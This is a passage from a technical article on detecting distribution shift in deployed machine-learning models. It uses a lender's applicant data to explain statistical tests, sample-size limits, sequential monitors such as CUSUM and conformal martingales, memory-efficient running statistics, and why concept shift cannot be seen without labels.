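- They rotated, moved or enlarged the images.
- They made tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier.
- They removed images of one class.
- They combined some of these changes.

Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and some came in three strengths. The researchers drew between 10 and 10,000 altered images, compared them with unaltered ones at the 5% significance level, and repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data.

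The best method overall used the classifier itself. It took the ten softmax shares that the classifier gave each image, ran a KS test on each share, and applied the Bonferroni correction. It detected these proportions of the shifts:

| New images | All shifts | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 96% |
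| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 76% | 100% |

With KS tests on the raw pixels, the overall detection rate was 36% with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. MMD on the raw pixels did about as well with 1,000 images (55%) but worse with 100 (28%). The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 new images because it compares every pair of images.

They also trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, and reported a change if it did better than chance on images it had not seen. Because the classifier needs enough new images to train on, this method detected 1% of the shifts from 10 images and 67% from 10,000.

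A batch test can detect a shift from the softmax shares even though they are often a poor guide to whether one image is unfamiliar, because it doesn't need to classify each image as familiar or unfamiliar. If blurring lowers the classifier's average confidence from 95% to 93%, hardly any single image will look unusual, but a thousand of them may show the difference. The method would still miss a shift that left the distribution of outputs unchanged.

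The percentages depend on the mix of shifts that Rabanser and colleagues chose, so the lender can't use them to decide how many applicants to collect. Even among "small" shifts, the detection rate from 10,000 images was 93% for the smallest rotations and movements but only 10% for the faintest noise. Detection also depended on the proportion of images altered. From 100 images, the method detected 64% of shifts when every image was altered, but 25% when only 10% of them were.

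The researchers' tests also flagged a shift in data they had not altered, the standard division of MNIST into training and test images, which is supposed to be random. Many of the images that differed most were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centered in the test set. A KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference is real but did not harm the classifier.

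A larger shift also left the classifier as accurate as before, although the tests detected it. The images came from COIL-100, which contains photographs of objects from all sides. The old images showed angles from 0° to 175°, and the new ones from 180° to 355°.

### More recent benchmarks

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated three of the 2018 tests, though not the one on softmax shares, and on average came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original detection rates. Their p-values also show that a shift is harder to detect when it affects fewer images. The KS tests on pixels typically needed 50 images to detect added noise when it affected every image, 200 when it affected half of them, and 10,000 when it affected a tenth.

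The researchers, most of whom work at the online retailer Trendyol, then tried the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from its recommendation system. They added an artificial yes-or-no label to each row, and partway through the table they changed the rule that produced the label. The tests compared the label and about ten other columns with an earlier sample.

Separate KS tests flagged every section of the table, including all those before the change that the researchers had made. The tests detected real differences in columns that resembled ID numbers, but those values differed only because the samples came from different parts of the table. An engineer who wants useful alarms therefore has to leave out columns that are bound to change, such as dates and serial numbers.

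A faster approximation of MMD did better. When the change was strong, it detected 80% of the affected sections and flagged 3% of the unaffected ones, though the 3% may be too low because some of the same sections were also used to set the threshold. It could not reliably detect weaker changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels in the whole table, even though each section had about 2.75 million rows.

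Far fewer inputs can be enough for a large shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. On one of these, a small network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Methods that scored single photographs had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77, but one batch test consistently detected the change with just 16 photographs. Another batch test rarely detected it until it had more. The batch tests' detection rates cover only batches that had changed, so a test that raised alarms too easily would also have scored well.

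### The minimum number for any test

Better tests can reduce the number of inputs needed, but only up to a point. Computer scientists have worked out the limit for inputs that fall into n categories. They measure the distance between two distributions p and q as

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

This is the *total variation distance*. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same category. If the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 40%, the share aged 25 or over falls from 90% to 60%, so the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

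In the standard problem, the expected distribution is uniform, so all n categories are equally common. A test must accept the uniform distribution and reject any distribution whose distance from it is more than ε, in each case with a fixed probability of being right, such as two thirds. Either answer counts as correct for a distribution that is not uniform but lies within ε of it.

As Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2022) explain in *On The Memory Complexity of Uniformity Testing*, the best test needs on the order of √n/ε² inputs, where n is the number of categories. With 10,000 categories and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 inputs, give or take a constant factor. With a million categories, it is about 100,000, so most categories need not appear. Halving ε quadruples the number of inputs.

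The square root arises because the test can count *collisions*, or pairs of inputs in the same category. A batch of m inputs contains about m²/2 pairs, and in a uniform distribution over n categories each pair has a 1/n chance of colliding. If half of the categories become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, the distance from uniform is 0.1. The chance of a collision then rises by 4%, because (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04.

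If the distribution is uniform over 10,000 categories, 7,071 inputs give about 2,500 collisions, with a standard deviation of about 50. The change would add about 100 collisions, or two standard deviations, so the test would usually detect it.

No other test can do much better, because nobody knows in advance which categories became more common. Only inputs that share a category give much evidence about this, and such repeats are rare until the batch has about √n inputs.

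### From a uniform distribution to any other

Real categories are rarely equally common, but a test for uniformity still works if the expected shares are known. Suppose the lender expects 50% of applicants from one country, 30% from a second and 20% from a third. It assigns five of ten buckets to the first country, three to the second and two to the third. Each new applicant goes into one of their country's buckets, chosen at random.

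If the applicants follow the expected distribution, every bucket receives 10% of them. If the shares are really 40%, 30% and 30%, each bucket receives 8%, 10% or 15%, depending on its country. The real shares are at distance 0.1 from the expected ones, and the bucket shares are also at distance 0.1 from uniform. Shares that don't divide evenly into buckets need some rounding, but Berg and colleagues cite a proof by Oded Goldreich that the general problem requires only a constant factor more inputs.

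The lender may know the expected shares only from a sample of old applicants. If the old and new samples are the same size, the sample size needed for a fixed ε grows with n^(2/3) instead of √n. For 10,000 categories, n^(2/3) is 464 and √n is 100. A much larger sample of old applicants reduces the number of new ones needed. *LOTTERY* (2026) proposes a test for cases with many old inputs and very few new ones.

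### Why tolerance costs more

The lender doesn't want an alarm for every tiny difference. A *tolerant* test must accept any distribution within one distance of the expected one, such as 0.05, and reject any beyond a larger distance, such as 0.1. For fixed distances, this takes on the order of n/log n inputs. With a million categories, n/log n is about 72,000 and √n is 1,000, so the tolerant test needs far more inputs, although the constant factors also differ.

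Counting collisions no longer works because a small change can produce more of them than a large one. Suppose one of 10,000 categories gains an extra 5% of all inputs and the others shrink slightly. The distance is only 0.05, so the test should accept the new distribution, but collisions become about 26 times as common. In the earlier example, the distance was 0.1 and collisions rose by 4%. To tell such cases apart, the test has to estimate how the differences are spread over the categories, which takes nearly as much data as estimating every share.

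Few inputs are needed when there are few categories. The lender can check that the share of applicants under 25 is between 8% and 12% by estimating it from a few thousand applicants. The number of inputs needed becomes a serious problem for images or combinations of many fields, where the number of categories is enormous. In those cases, the lender can choose a few quantities that matter, such as age, income and the model's score, and set a tolerance for each.

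### Repeated testing and CUSUM

So far, the number of inputs has been fixed in advance, but a lender receives applications continuously. Even one test a day at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year. If the lender tests all the applicants so far after each new one arrives, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if the distribution never changes.

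Statisticians therefore judge such a monitor by two averages. The *average run length* is the time until a false alarm, and the *detection delay* is the time between a real change and the alarm. Improving one usually worsens the other.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total S of how far recent values exceed a reference value k:

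S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x_today − k)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total S reaches a threshold h. S never falls below zero, so a long period without change cannot build up a deficit that would hide a later change.

Suppose the lender counts how many of each day's first 100 applicants are under 25. It expects 10 and wants to notice a rise to 14, so it sets k halfway between them, at 12. In this example, the rise begins on day 6:

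| Day | Applicants under 25 | Count minus 12 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 13 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | +3 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | +2 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | +3 | 11 |

A threshold of 3 gives a false alarm on day 2. A threshold of 6 gives an alarm on day 8, the third day of the rise, and a threshold of 10 gives one on day 10. Testing each day's count separately for an increase at the 5% level would require a count of at least 16, so it would have missed the change on all ten days.

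If applicants are independent of each other, the long-run averages are approximately:

| Threshold | Days until a false alarm | Days to detect a rise to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 45 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 240 | 5.5 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 10 makes false alarms 20 times rarer and adds only three and a half days to the detection delay. Testing each day separately would detect the rise more slowly at a similar false alarm rate. With a cut-off of 19 applicants, false alarms would occur once every 220 days, about as rarely as with the highest CUSUM threshold, and detection would take ten days on average.

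CUSUM works this well because the lender knew what to look for. Detecting a fall in the number of young applicants would require a second running total, and a change in incomes would not affect either total. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that the standard method requires very strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change, and that in practice people usually don't know what the change will look like.

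### Betting against "nothing has changed"

*Conformal test martingales* need fewer assumptions. They test whether the inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same inputs is equally likely. This is true when the inputs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, whatever that distribution is. The method has three steps:

1. It gives each new input a score for strangeness, such as its distance from the nearest training example.
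2. It ranks the score among those of earlier inputs. The *conformal p-value* is the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. It bets imaginary money that the p-values will not be spread evenly. For example, it starts with 1 unit and multiplies its money by 1.5 − p after each input, where p is the p-value.

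If the p-values are spread evenly, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the inputs become stranger and the p-values stay around 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.4, and the bettor's money exceeds 100 after 14 inputs.

By *Ville's inequality*, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c in a fair game of this kind is at most 1/c. An alarm set to go off when the money reaches 100 times its starting amount therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring continues, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) note in *Retrain or not retrain*. The lender can check the total after every applicant without increasing this risk.

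The method was tested by training models on white wines and then switching the inputs to red ones. The betting money was split between betting that p-values would be small, betting that they would be large, and not betting. With the distance to the nearest training example as the score and an alarm threshold of 100, the method took a median of 29 red wines to detect the change. Scores based on the models' prediction errors took longer, with medians from 55 to 720 wines, and also required each wine's correct quality rating.

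This method detects a change more slowly after a long period without one, because the bettor gradually loses money during that period. If only 0.001 units are left when a change occurs, the money has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. At a multiplier of 1.4 per input, that takes 35 inputs, compared with 14 when starting from 1 unit.

Vovk and colleagues address this with a version of CUSUM that divides the current money by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches c, so past losses no longer matter. On a logarithmic scale, this is a running total that restarts from zero. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually happen, but on average it takes at least c inputs. With c = 10,000, the median delay in the wine experiment was again 29.

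The speed of detection still depends on the score. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that update their hypothesis about what has changed as inputs arrive. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the reviews, which soon included questions about atmosphere. It detected the change sooner than fixed monitors with the same nominal false alarm level, including one that the researchers had designed around the correct topic.

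This flexibility also weakens the guarantee. The monitor estimates normal behavior from a set of earlier inputs, and Zhou and colleagues' proof that it controls false alarms holds only as that set grows without limit. In their experiments, 30 earlier inputs were enough.

### Regular cycles and slow changes

These guarantees do not cover ordinary patterns in time. If young people mostly apply at weekends, the order of applicants is not arbitrary, and a martingale may eventually raise an alarm about the weekly cycle. The lender could reduce this problem by comparing each Saturday with earlier ones, but would then have fewer inputs for each comparison.

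A slow change can go undetected if the lender always compares this week with last week. If the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 40% over 100 weeks, it changes by only 0.3 percentage points a week. With a few hundred applicants a week, no weekly comparison is likely to detect the rise, but a comparison with a fixed sample from the first year would. Vovk and colleagues saw a similar effect in some of their tests. The bettor's money stopped growing because red wines had become common among the earlier inputs and no longer looked strange.

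## What does it cost to keep running statistics of the inputs?

To compare new inputs with old ones, a program needs some record of the old ones. The record can take up a few numbers per feature or many gigabytes, depending on which changes the program has to detect.

### Means and variances

A program can keep the mean and variance of a feature without storing any past values. The usual method, which B. P. Welford published in 1962, updates the mean and a total Q when the nth value x arrives:

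new mean = old mean + (x − old mean) / n

new Q = old Q + (x − old mean) × (x − new mean)

Q is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, so the variance is Q/(n − 1). For five applicants with these incomes, in thousands of dollars, the program computes:

| n | Income | Mean | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 500 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |

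The variance is 1,000/4 = 250, so the standard deviation is about 15.8. The program stores two numbers per feature plus one shared count. For 1,000 features, this takes about 16 kilobytes of memory. Each input requires about 6,000 arithmetic operations, which take a few microseconds.

Calculating the variance from running sums of the values and their squares can fail silently, though it might seem simpler. Computers often record times as seconds since 1970, now about 1.8 billion. The square of that number has 19 digits, but an ordinary 8-byte floating-point number holds only about 16. If the times differ by only a few seconds, rounding errors can swamp the variance or even make it negative. Welford's method avoids this by working with differences from the mean.

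A mean over all past inputs reacts slowly to change. If 100,000 applicants had an average income of $40,000 and the next 1,000 average $60,000, the overall mean rises only to about $40,200. Giving each new input a constant weight such as 0.01, instead of 1/n, produces an *exponential moving average*, which would reach nearly $60,000 after the same 1,000 applicants. This average also varies more by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1,100 in this example.

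### Correlations

Like separate KS tests, separate means and variances for each feature can't show that the relationship between two features has reversed. Suppose three applicants have incomes of 20, 40 and 60 and debts of 5, 10 and 15, in that order. If the next three have the same incomes but debts of 15, 10 and 5, the means and variances stay the same.

One more number would reveal the change. The *covariance* is the average product of the two features' distances from their means (again dividing by n − 1), and it goes from 100 to −100. A program can update it in much the same way as a variance. The trouble is the number of pairs. With d features, there are d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances, so at 8 bytes each the storage grows quickly:

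| Inputs | Features | Means and variances | All variances and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 1,000 numerical columns | 1,000 | 16 kB | 4 MB |
| Last features of ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 33 kB | 17 MB |
| Color image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 2.4 MB | 91 GB |

Tracking covariances among raw pixels requires about 11 billion updates for each new image, more than the roughly 4 billion multiplications ResNet-50 uses to classify it. Tracking covariances among a network's features therefore takes much less computation.

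Covariances still miss patterns that appear only when three features are considered together. Suppose a form has three independent yes-or-no fields, each "yes" half the time, and the inputs then change so that every form has an even number of yeses. Each field is still "yes" half the time and every pair is still independent, so no covariance changes. Tracking all triples of 1,000 features would take another 166 million numbers, or 1.3 GB.

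### Reservoirs and quantile sketches

A program can keep a random sample of whole inputs instead of choosing statistics in advance. *Reservoir sampling* does this without knowing how many inputs will arrive. To keep k inputs, the program stores the first k, then stores each later input, number t, with probability k/t, overwriting a randomly chosen stored input. With k = 1,000, the millionth applicant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering the reservoir.

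Every applicant so far is equally likely to be in the sample. Before applicant t arrives, each earlier applicant is in the sample with probability k/(t − 1). The new applicant replaces any given member of the sample with probability 1/t, so each earlier applicant is still in the sample with probability k/(t − 1) × (t − 1)/t = k/t, the same as for the new applicant.

A reservoir of 1,000 applications estimates a share of 10% with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, however long the stream. Halving the error takes four times the memory. Because the reservoir contains complete applications, the lender can use it to check a correlation nobody had thought to track. But it will probably miss rare groups. If one applicant in 10,000 is from Portugal, the reservoir has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

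The reservoir also contains few recent inputs. After a million applicants, only about ten of its 1,000 entries come from the latest 10,000, so the lender would need a separate sample of new applicants to compare with it. SeqDrift2, a change detector covered in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017), keeps several samples, one of which uses reservoir sampling. It generally needs more memory than detectors that update only a few variables.

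For a single numerical feature, a *quantile sketch* uses memory more efficiently. It estimates what share of values lies below any cut-off, which is what a KS test needs. One kind fills a buffer, sorts it, and keeps every other value, counting each one twice. Suppose the buffer contains the ages 19, 22, 25, 31, 38, 44, 52 and 67. A coin flip decides whether the sketch keeps 19, 25, 38 and 52 or 22, 31, 44 and 67. Five of the original ages are below 40. The first set gives an estimate of six and the second gives four, so the estimate is right on average and off by at most one.

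The surviving values go into a second buffer, which the sketch thins in the same way when it is full, and so on. With buffers of 1,000 values, a million inputs need about 11 buffers, or 88 kB, compared with 8 MB to store every value. The estimated share of values below a cut-off is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, and never by more than about one. A reservoir of the same size would have a standard error of about 0.5 points near the median. But a separate sketch for each feature would miss the reversed correlation between income and debt.

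### An adaptive window

A program also has to decide how much of the past to include in its statistics. A short window of recent values gives noisy statistics, while a long one mixes old and new behavior. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed ADWIN, which adjusts the window's length to the data. As *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes it, ADWIN adds each new value to its window and then considers every way to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part.

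For values between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the threshold is

√(½ × (1/n_old + 1/n_new) × ln(4W/δ))

where n_old and n_new are the sizes of the two parts, W is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Suppose the window contains 1,000 applicants, of whom 10% are under 25, and the share then rises to 40%. With δ = 0.05, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the threshold after about 70 new applicants. The KS limit in the earlier example took about 20, but that test ran only once, while ADWIN tests every split after every applicant.

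To save memory, ADWIN groups values into buckets of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more and stores only summaries of each bucket. According to *An Eager Splitting Strategy for Online Decision Trees* (2020), memory use is on the order of M log(W/M), where W is the window length and M sets how many buckets of each size ADWIN keeps. With M = 5, a window of a million values needs about 90 buckets. ADWIN can split the window only between buckets, and the oldest bucket may contain about a tenth of all the values, so old changes are harder to date precisely.

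ADWIN's average work per value does not grow with its window. Even so, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues found in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* that ADWIN limits how many values a system can process per second, and they divided its work among processors.

Each ADWIN window tracks a single number, often the model's error, which can't be computed without labels. The detector in *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2023) instead uses a model, such as a neural network, to compress and reconstruct whole inputs. The time and memory it needs grow in proportion to the window unless the engineer sets a cap, and inputs may arrive faster than the network can process them.

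### Trading memory for more inputs

With less memory, a test needs more inputs. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Communication and Memory Efficient Testing of Discrete Distributions*, worked out this trade-off for testing whether n categories are equally common. Their method makes one pass over the inputs:

1. It fills half of its memory with the categories of the first inputs.
2. For each later input, it counts how many of the stored categories match, adds this to a running total, and discards the input.
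3. It rejects the uniform distribution if the average number of matches is too high. (It also rejects early if any category appears more than ten times among the stored ones.)

With m bits of memory, this takes on the order of n log n/(mε⁴) inputs, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares (twice the total variation distance).

Suppose the lender divides each of ten fields into four ranges, which gives about a million categories. Each category takes 20 bits, so 10,000 bits leave room for 250 stored categories. For ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 32,000 inputs. Without a memory limit, √n/ε² gives 4,000 inputs, an eighth as many, but storing them would take 80,000 bits, eight times the memory.

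These values are within the theorem's range if its unstated constants are ignored. The range runs from on the order of log n/ε⁶ bits, or about 1,300, to roughly n^0.9, or about 250,000. But the constants matter in practice. With 250 stored categories and 32,000 later inputs, a uniform distribution produces about eight matches. If half the categories became 50% more common and the other half 50% less common, there would be about ten, a difference that chance alone could easily cause. For the difference to reach two standard deviations, the test would need about 256,000 inputs, compared with roughly 11,000 for a test with unlimited memory.

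Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no one-pass test can do much better over a range of memory sizes that includes this example, ignoring constant factors. Canonne and Yang's *Simpler Distribution Testing with Little Memory* (2023) achieves the same trade-off with a simpler method that works for more memory sizes. The method divides the inputs into small batches, counts how many categories are missing from each, and averages the counts. If some categories are more common than others, inputs repeat more often, so more categories are missing.

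When memory is very small, Canonne and Yang merge categories at random into groups and count the inputs in each group. This saves space but makes a change harder to detect, because increases and decreases within a group partly cancel each other out.

If the lender stores its applications on disk, the test could read them several times. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Multi-Pass Streaming Lower Bounds for Uniformity Testing*, proved that

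passes × bits of memory × inputs

must be at least on the order of n/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 bits, this means at least about 40,000 inputs for one pass or 4,000 for ten. With 10,000 bits it gives only 400 for one pass, fewer than a test needs even with unlimited memory, so the result leaves open how much rereading would help there. Such gaps are common. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, write that they know of no non-trivial problem for which the full relationship between memory and inputs has been worked out.

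The memory savings hardly matter for a single test on a server, since 80,000 bits is only 10 kB. They could matter on a small sensor, or for a bank that would need 100 GB to run a separate test for each of ten million customers.

### Statistics already stored in a network

Some neural networks already contain running statistics. *Batch normalization*, a common component of image classifiers, rescales the output z of each unit:

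(z − mean) / √(variance + a small constant)

The network then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) explains. The software also keeps an exponential moving average of each, which the network uses after training. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of these stored averages, which take up about 0.2 MB.

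An engineer can compare the stored means and variances with those of new inputs. If a unit has a stored mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an average of 0.4 over 100 independent inputs is four standard errors from the stored mean. But with about 26,500 units, one or two would differ by that much by chance, so the test needs a correction for the number of units.

This comparison can also detect some changes in correlation. Suppose two features, x and y, are each +1 or −1, and a unit outputs ReLU(x + y). If x and y always agree, the unit outputs 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 1. If they always disagree, it always outputs 0. The mean reveals the reversal only because this unit combines the two features. If no unit combines them, the stored numbers miss the change, just as other separate means and variances do.

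The stored values also affect how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment in *ReAct* (2021), replacing them with the mean and variance of a batch of unfamiliar images made the units' outputs look regular, with nearly constant means and standard deviations. The mismatch between the old statistics and the new inputs had therefore helped make the images look unusual, and recalculating the statistics removed that evidence.

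The same thing can happen by accident. In PyTorch, a widely used library, a network left in training mode normalizes each batch with its own statistics and updates the stored averages as it goes. The network may adapt to foggy photographs, but it gradually overwrites the record of what clear ones looked like. An engineer who wants to use the stored averages for monitoring should keep a fixed copy. Most language models have no such record, because they normalize each input separately and store no averages.

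### Overhead in running programs

Engineers may leave out a check because of the extra work it gives the computer. For example, the Ariane 5 engineers left some number conversions unprotected partly to stay under a limit on the computer's workload. Several research tools show how much extra work it takes to monitor a program's values in detail.

*Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) presents DIDUCE, a tool that learns the normal values of variables in Java programs. For each value it tracks, DIDUCE stores only about three numbers: how often the program reached that point in the code, the first value, and which binary digits have never changed. If the ages so far range from 18 to 97, and each of their seven binary digits has been both 0 and 1, DIDUCE would accept 120, which also fits in seven digits, but report 400, which needs nine. After that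 report, it would relax its rule and accept any age up to 511 without a warning.

DIDUCE needs little storage, but it made four Java programs run 6 to 20 times slower. It did find serious bugs. In a simulator of computer memory, it found that a status that had always been 0 or 1 became 2 after nearly an hour of normal running time, a case the code did not handle. The simulator gave no error, and engineers were already using its results to make design decisions.

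Daikon learns more complicated rules, including relationships between up to three variables. It starts with every rule of certain types, such as "x is odd" or "x equals y", and discards those that the observed values contradict. Perkins and Ernst (2004), in *Efficient Incremental Algorithms for Dynamic Detection of Likely Invariants*, calculated that the simplest version would start with over 750 million candidate rules for flex, a standard Linux tool. By leaving out redundant rules, their best version processed a 9.2 GB record of the program's values with less than 750 MB of memory. It read each observation once and then discarded it. An alternative that read the record five times had to store the whole record, so it ran out of memory.

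DIDUCE and Daikon learn which values occur, but not how often. Daikon might detect the first applicant whose debt exceeds their income, but neither tool would detect an increase in applicants under 25.

Artemis (Fei and Midkiff, 2005) reduces the overhead of monitoring by using a quick check to decide when to monitor fully. When a program enters a function, Artemis checks whether the variables look like those in earlier runs. If they do, the program runs an ordinary copy of the function. If not, it runs a copy with full monitoring. In the paper's tests, these checks alone slowed seven benchmark programs by an average of 11%, with individual results from about zero to 19%.

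Monitoring with Artemis therefore usually adds more overhead than the 11% minimum. When Fei and Midkiff combined it with a version of DIDUCE for the C language, the average overhead on six programs fell from 98% to 23%. But only half of the 20 most important warnings from full monitoring were still in the top 20. Fei and Midkiff attribute the loss partly to the simplified check and partly to DIDUCE's ranking, which depends on how often it has examined each value.

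Engineers often monitor machine learning models in a separate system to avoid slowing them down. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes designs that separate monitoring from the service that makes predictions. The service sends a copy of each input to another program, which calculates the statistics later. This removes most of the delay, but the system must still transfer and process the copies, which come to about 86 GB a day at 1,000 inputs a second and 1 kB each. A separate monitor may also detect an unfamiliar input only after the customer has received the answer.

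### Reference data, privacy and staff time

The lender needs reliable reference data to compare with the statistics of new inputs. It has to choose a period that represents normal business, remove faulty records, and store the reference data with the matching version of the model. If the reference year included a month of misread incomes, similar errors would look normal later. The lender may also have to repeat this work each time it retrains the model or opens a new sales channel.

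A reservoir contains real applicants' details, so the lender has to protect them and may have to delete some on request. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing* (2023) notes that several methods use stored batch-normalization averages in place of the training data partly for privacy. Summaries seem safer than a reservoir, but they can still reveal individual data. In the example of Welford's method, the fifth applicant raised the mean income from 35 to 40. Anyone who saw both means could calculate that applicant's income as 5 × 40 − 4 × 35 = 60. Publishing the mean once a month instead of after every applicant would make this much harder.

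Somebody must also choose the thresholds and investigate the alarms. If the lender tests 20 features once a day at the 1% level, it can expect 73 false alarms a year. Investigating them for half an hour each would take about 36 hours, which probably costs more than the calculations. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared five common detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring periods, with and without gradual changes, and found that the settings materially affected how reliable the monitoring was.

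Someone also has to read the warnings. In one run of the simulator, DIDUCE issued 710 warnings about changed values. Its developers easily found the rare status value because it caused the largest drop in confidence of the run. But they overlooked a warning that the simulated time had moved backwards, because it appeared early in the run, and they discovered that bug later by other means.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. Running statistics cover observation and supply the numbers for detection, but people still have to do much of the rest.

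### Checking only some inputs

The simplest way to reduce computing and storage is to examine a random sample of inputs, such as 1%. A statistical test still needs the same number of examined inputs, so 100 times as many must arrive. If a change takes 20 applicants to detect, the lender must wait for about 2,000. At 100 applicants a day, that takes 20 days instead of a few hours. A website with a million visitors an hour would wait only a few seconds.

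Sampling is much worse at catching single bad inputs. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing the 400-year-old applicant, and even if there were ten such applicants, it would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The lender should therefore check every age against a limit, which takes almost no computation, and use sampling for computationally intensive tests of the overall distribution.

Some systems adjust the sampling rate. Fei and Midkiff describe a method that monitors rarely used parts of a program at a higher rate than common ones, so every part that runs gets some monitoring. They point out that it still can't catch a bug that occurs only once. The lender could similarly examine every application from a rare country and 1% of the others. To estimate overall shares, it would then have to count each application in the 1% sample 100 times. Otherwise, applicants from rare countries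 would look far more common than they are.

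## Can a system tell harmful shifts from harmless ones without correct answers?

It can do so only by assuming something about how the correct answers behave, because some harmful shifts don't affect the inputs at all.

### Why pure concept shift is invisible

Suppose that interest rates rise and applicants of every kind become twice as likely to default, while the same mix of people keeps applying. The lender's model now gives everyone too low a risk. This is a pure concept shift, since p(y|x) has changed and p(x) has not. No monitor that lacks labels can notice it, for a simple reason:

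1. Such a monitor computes its alarm from the new inputs and from things that don't depend on the new answers, such as the old data, the model's scores and random numbers.
2. The new inputs follow the same distribution p(x) as before.
3. The chance of an alarm is therefore the same as before, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate.

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate detects 5% of these shifts, regardless of its design or how many inputs it collects.

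A detector that works without correct answers can miss a large drop in accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* simulated concept shift by scrambling the correct answers in ten datasets without editing the inputs, then tested its own label-free detector, CALD. On nine datasets, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, a forest-cover dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. The paper attributes this rise to its sampling, which had slightly changed the mix of inputs. A careless benchmark could therefore make a detector look sensitive to concept shift when it is responding to an accidental change in the mix of inputs.

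The experiment used only two random seeds, and on one of the nine datasets the AUROC was already 0.88 with no shift. But the conclusion rests on the proof, not on these numbers. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) changed only the answers in data on 1.37 million real loans. Every label-free measure stayed exactly the same, which also follows without an experiment, because none of them uses the answers.

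The researchers also ran a counterpart to the scrambling experiment with label shift, changing how common each answer was. This barely affected accuracy, yet CALD detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. The detector therefore often picked up changes that did little damage, while missing ones that severely reduced the model's accuracy.

### Where the harm comes from when the answers hold still

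Label-free methods therefore usually assume covariate shift. If p(y|x) stays the same, the model's error rate can change only because different inputs arrive:

new error rate − old error rate = sum over all x of (q(x) − p(x)) × e(x)

Here q(x) is the new distribution of inputs and e(x) is the model's error rate on input x.

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 20% of applicants under 25 and 5% of the others. When the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 11%. If the model were wrong about 5% of both groups, the same shift would be harmless. A test that uses only ages can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the tests on the COIL-100 photographs detected a change that didn't reduce accuracy.

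The lender can estimate e(x) for young applicants from old loans. It has no old loans to applicants from Portugal, so it needs some other sign that the model may be wrong about them.

### Detection by disagreement

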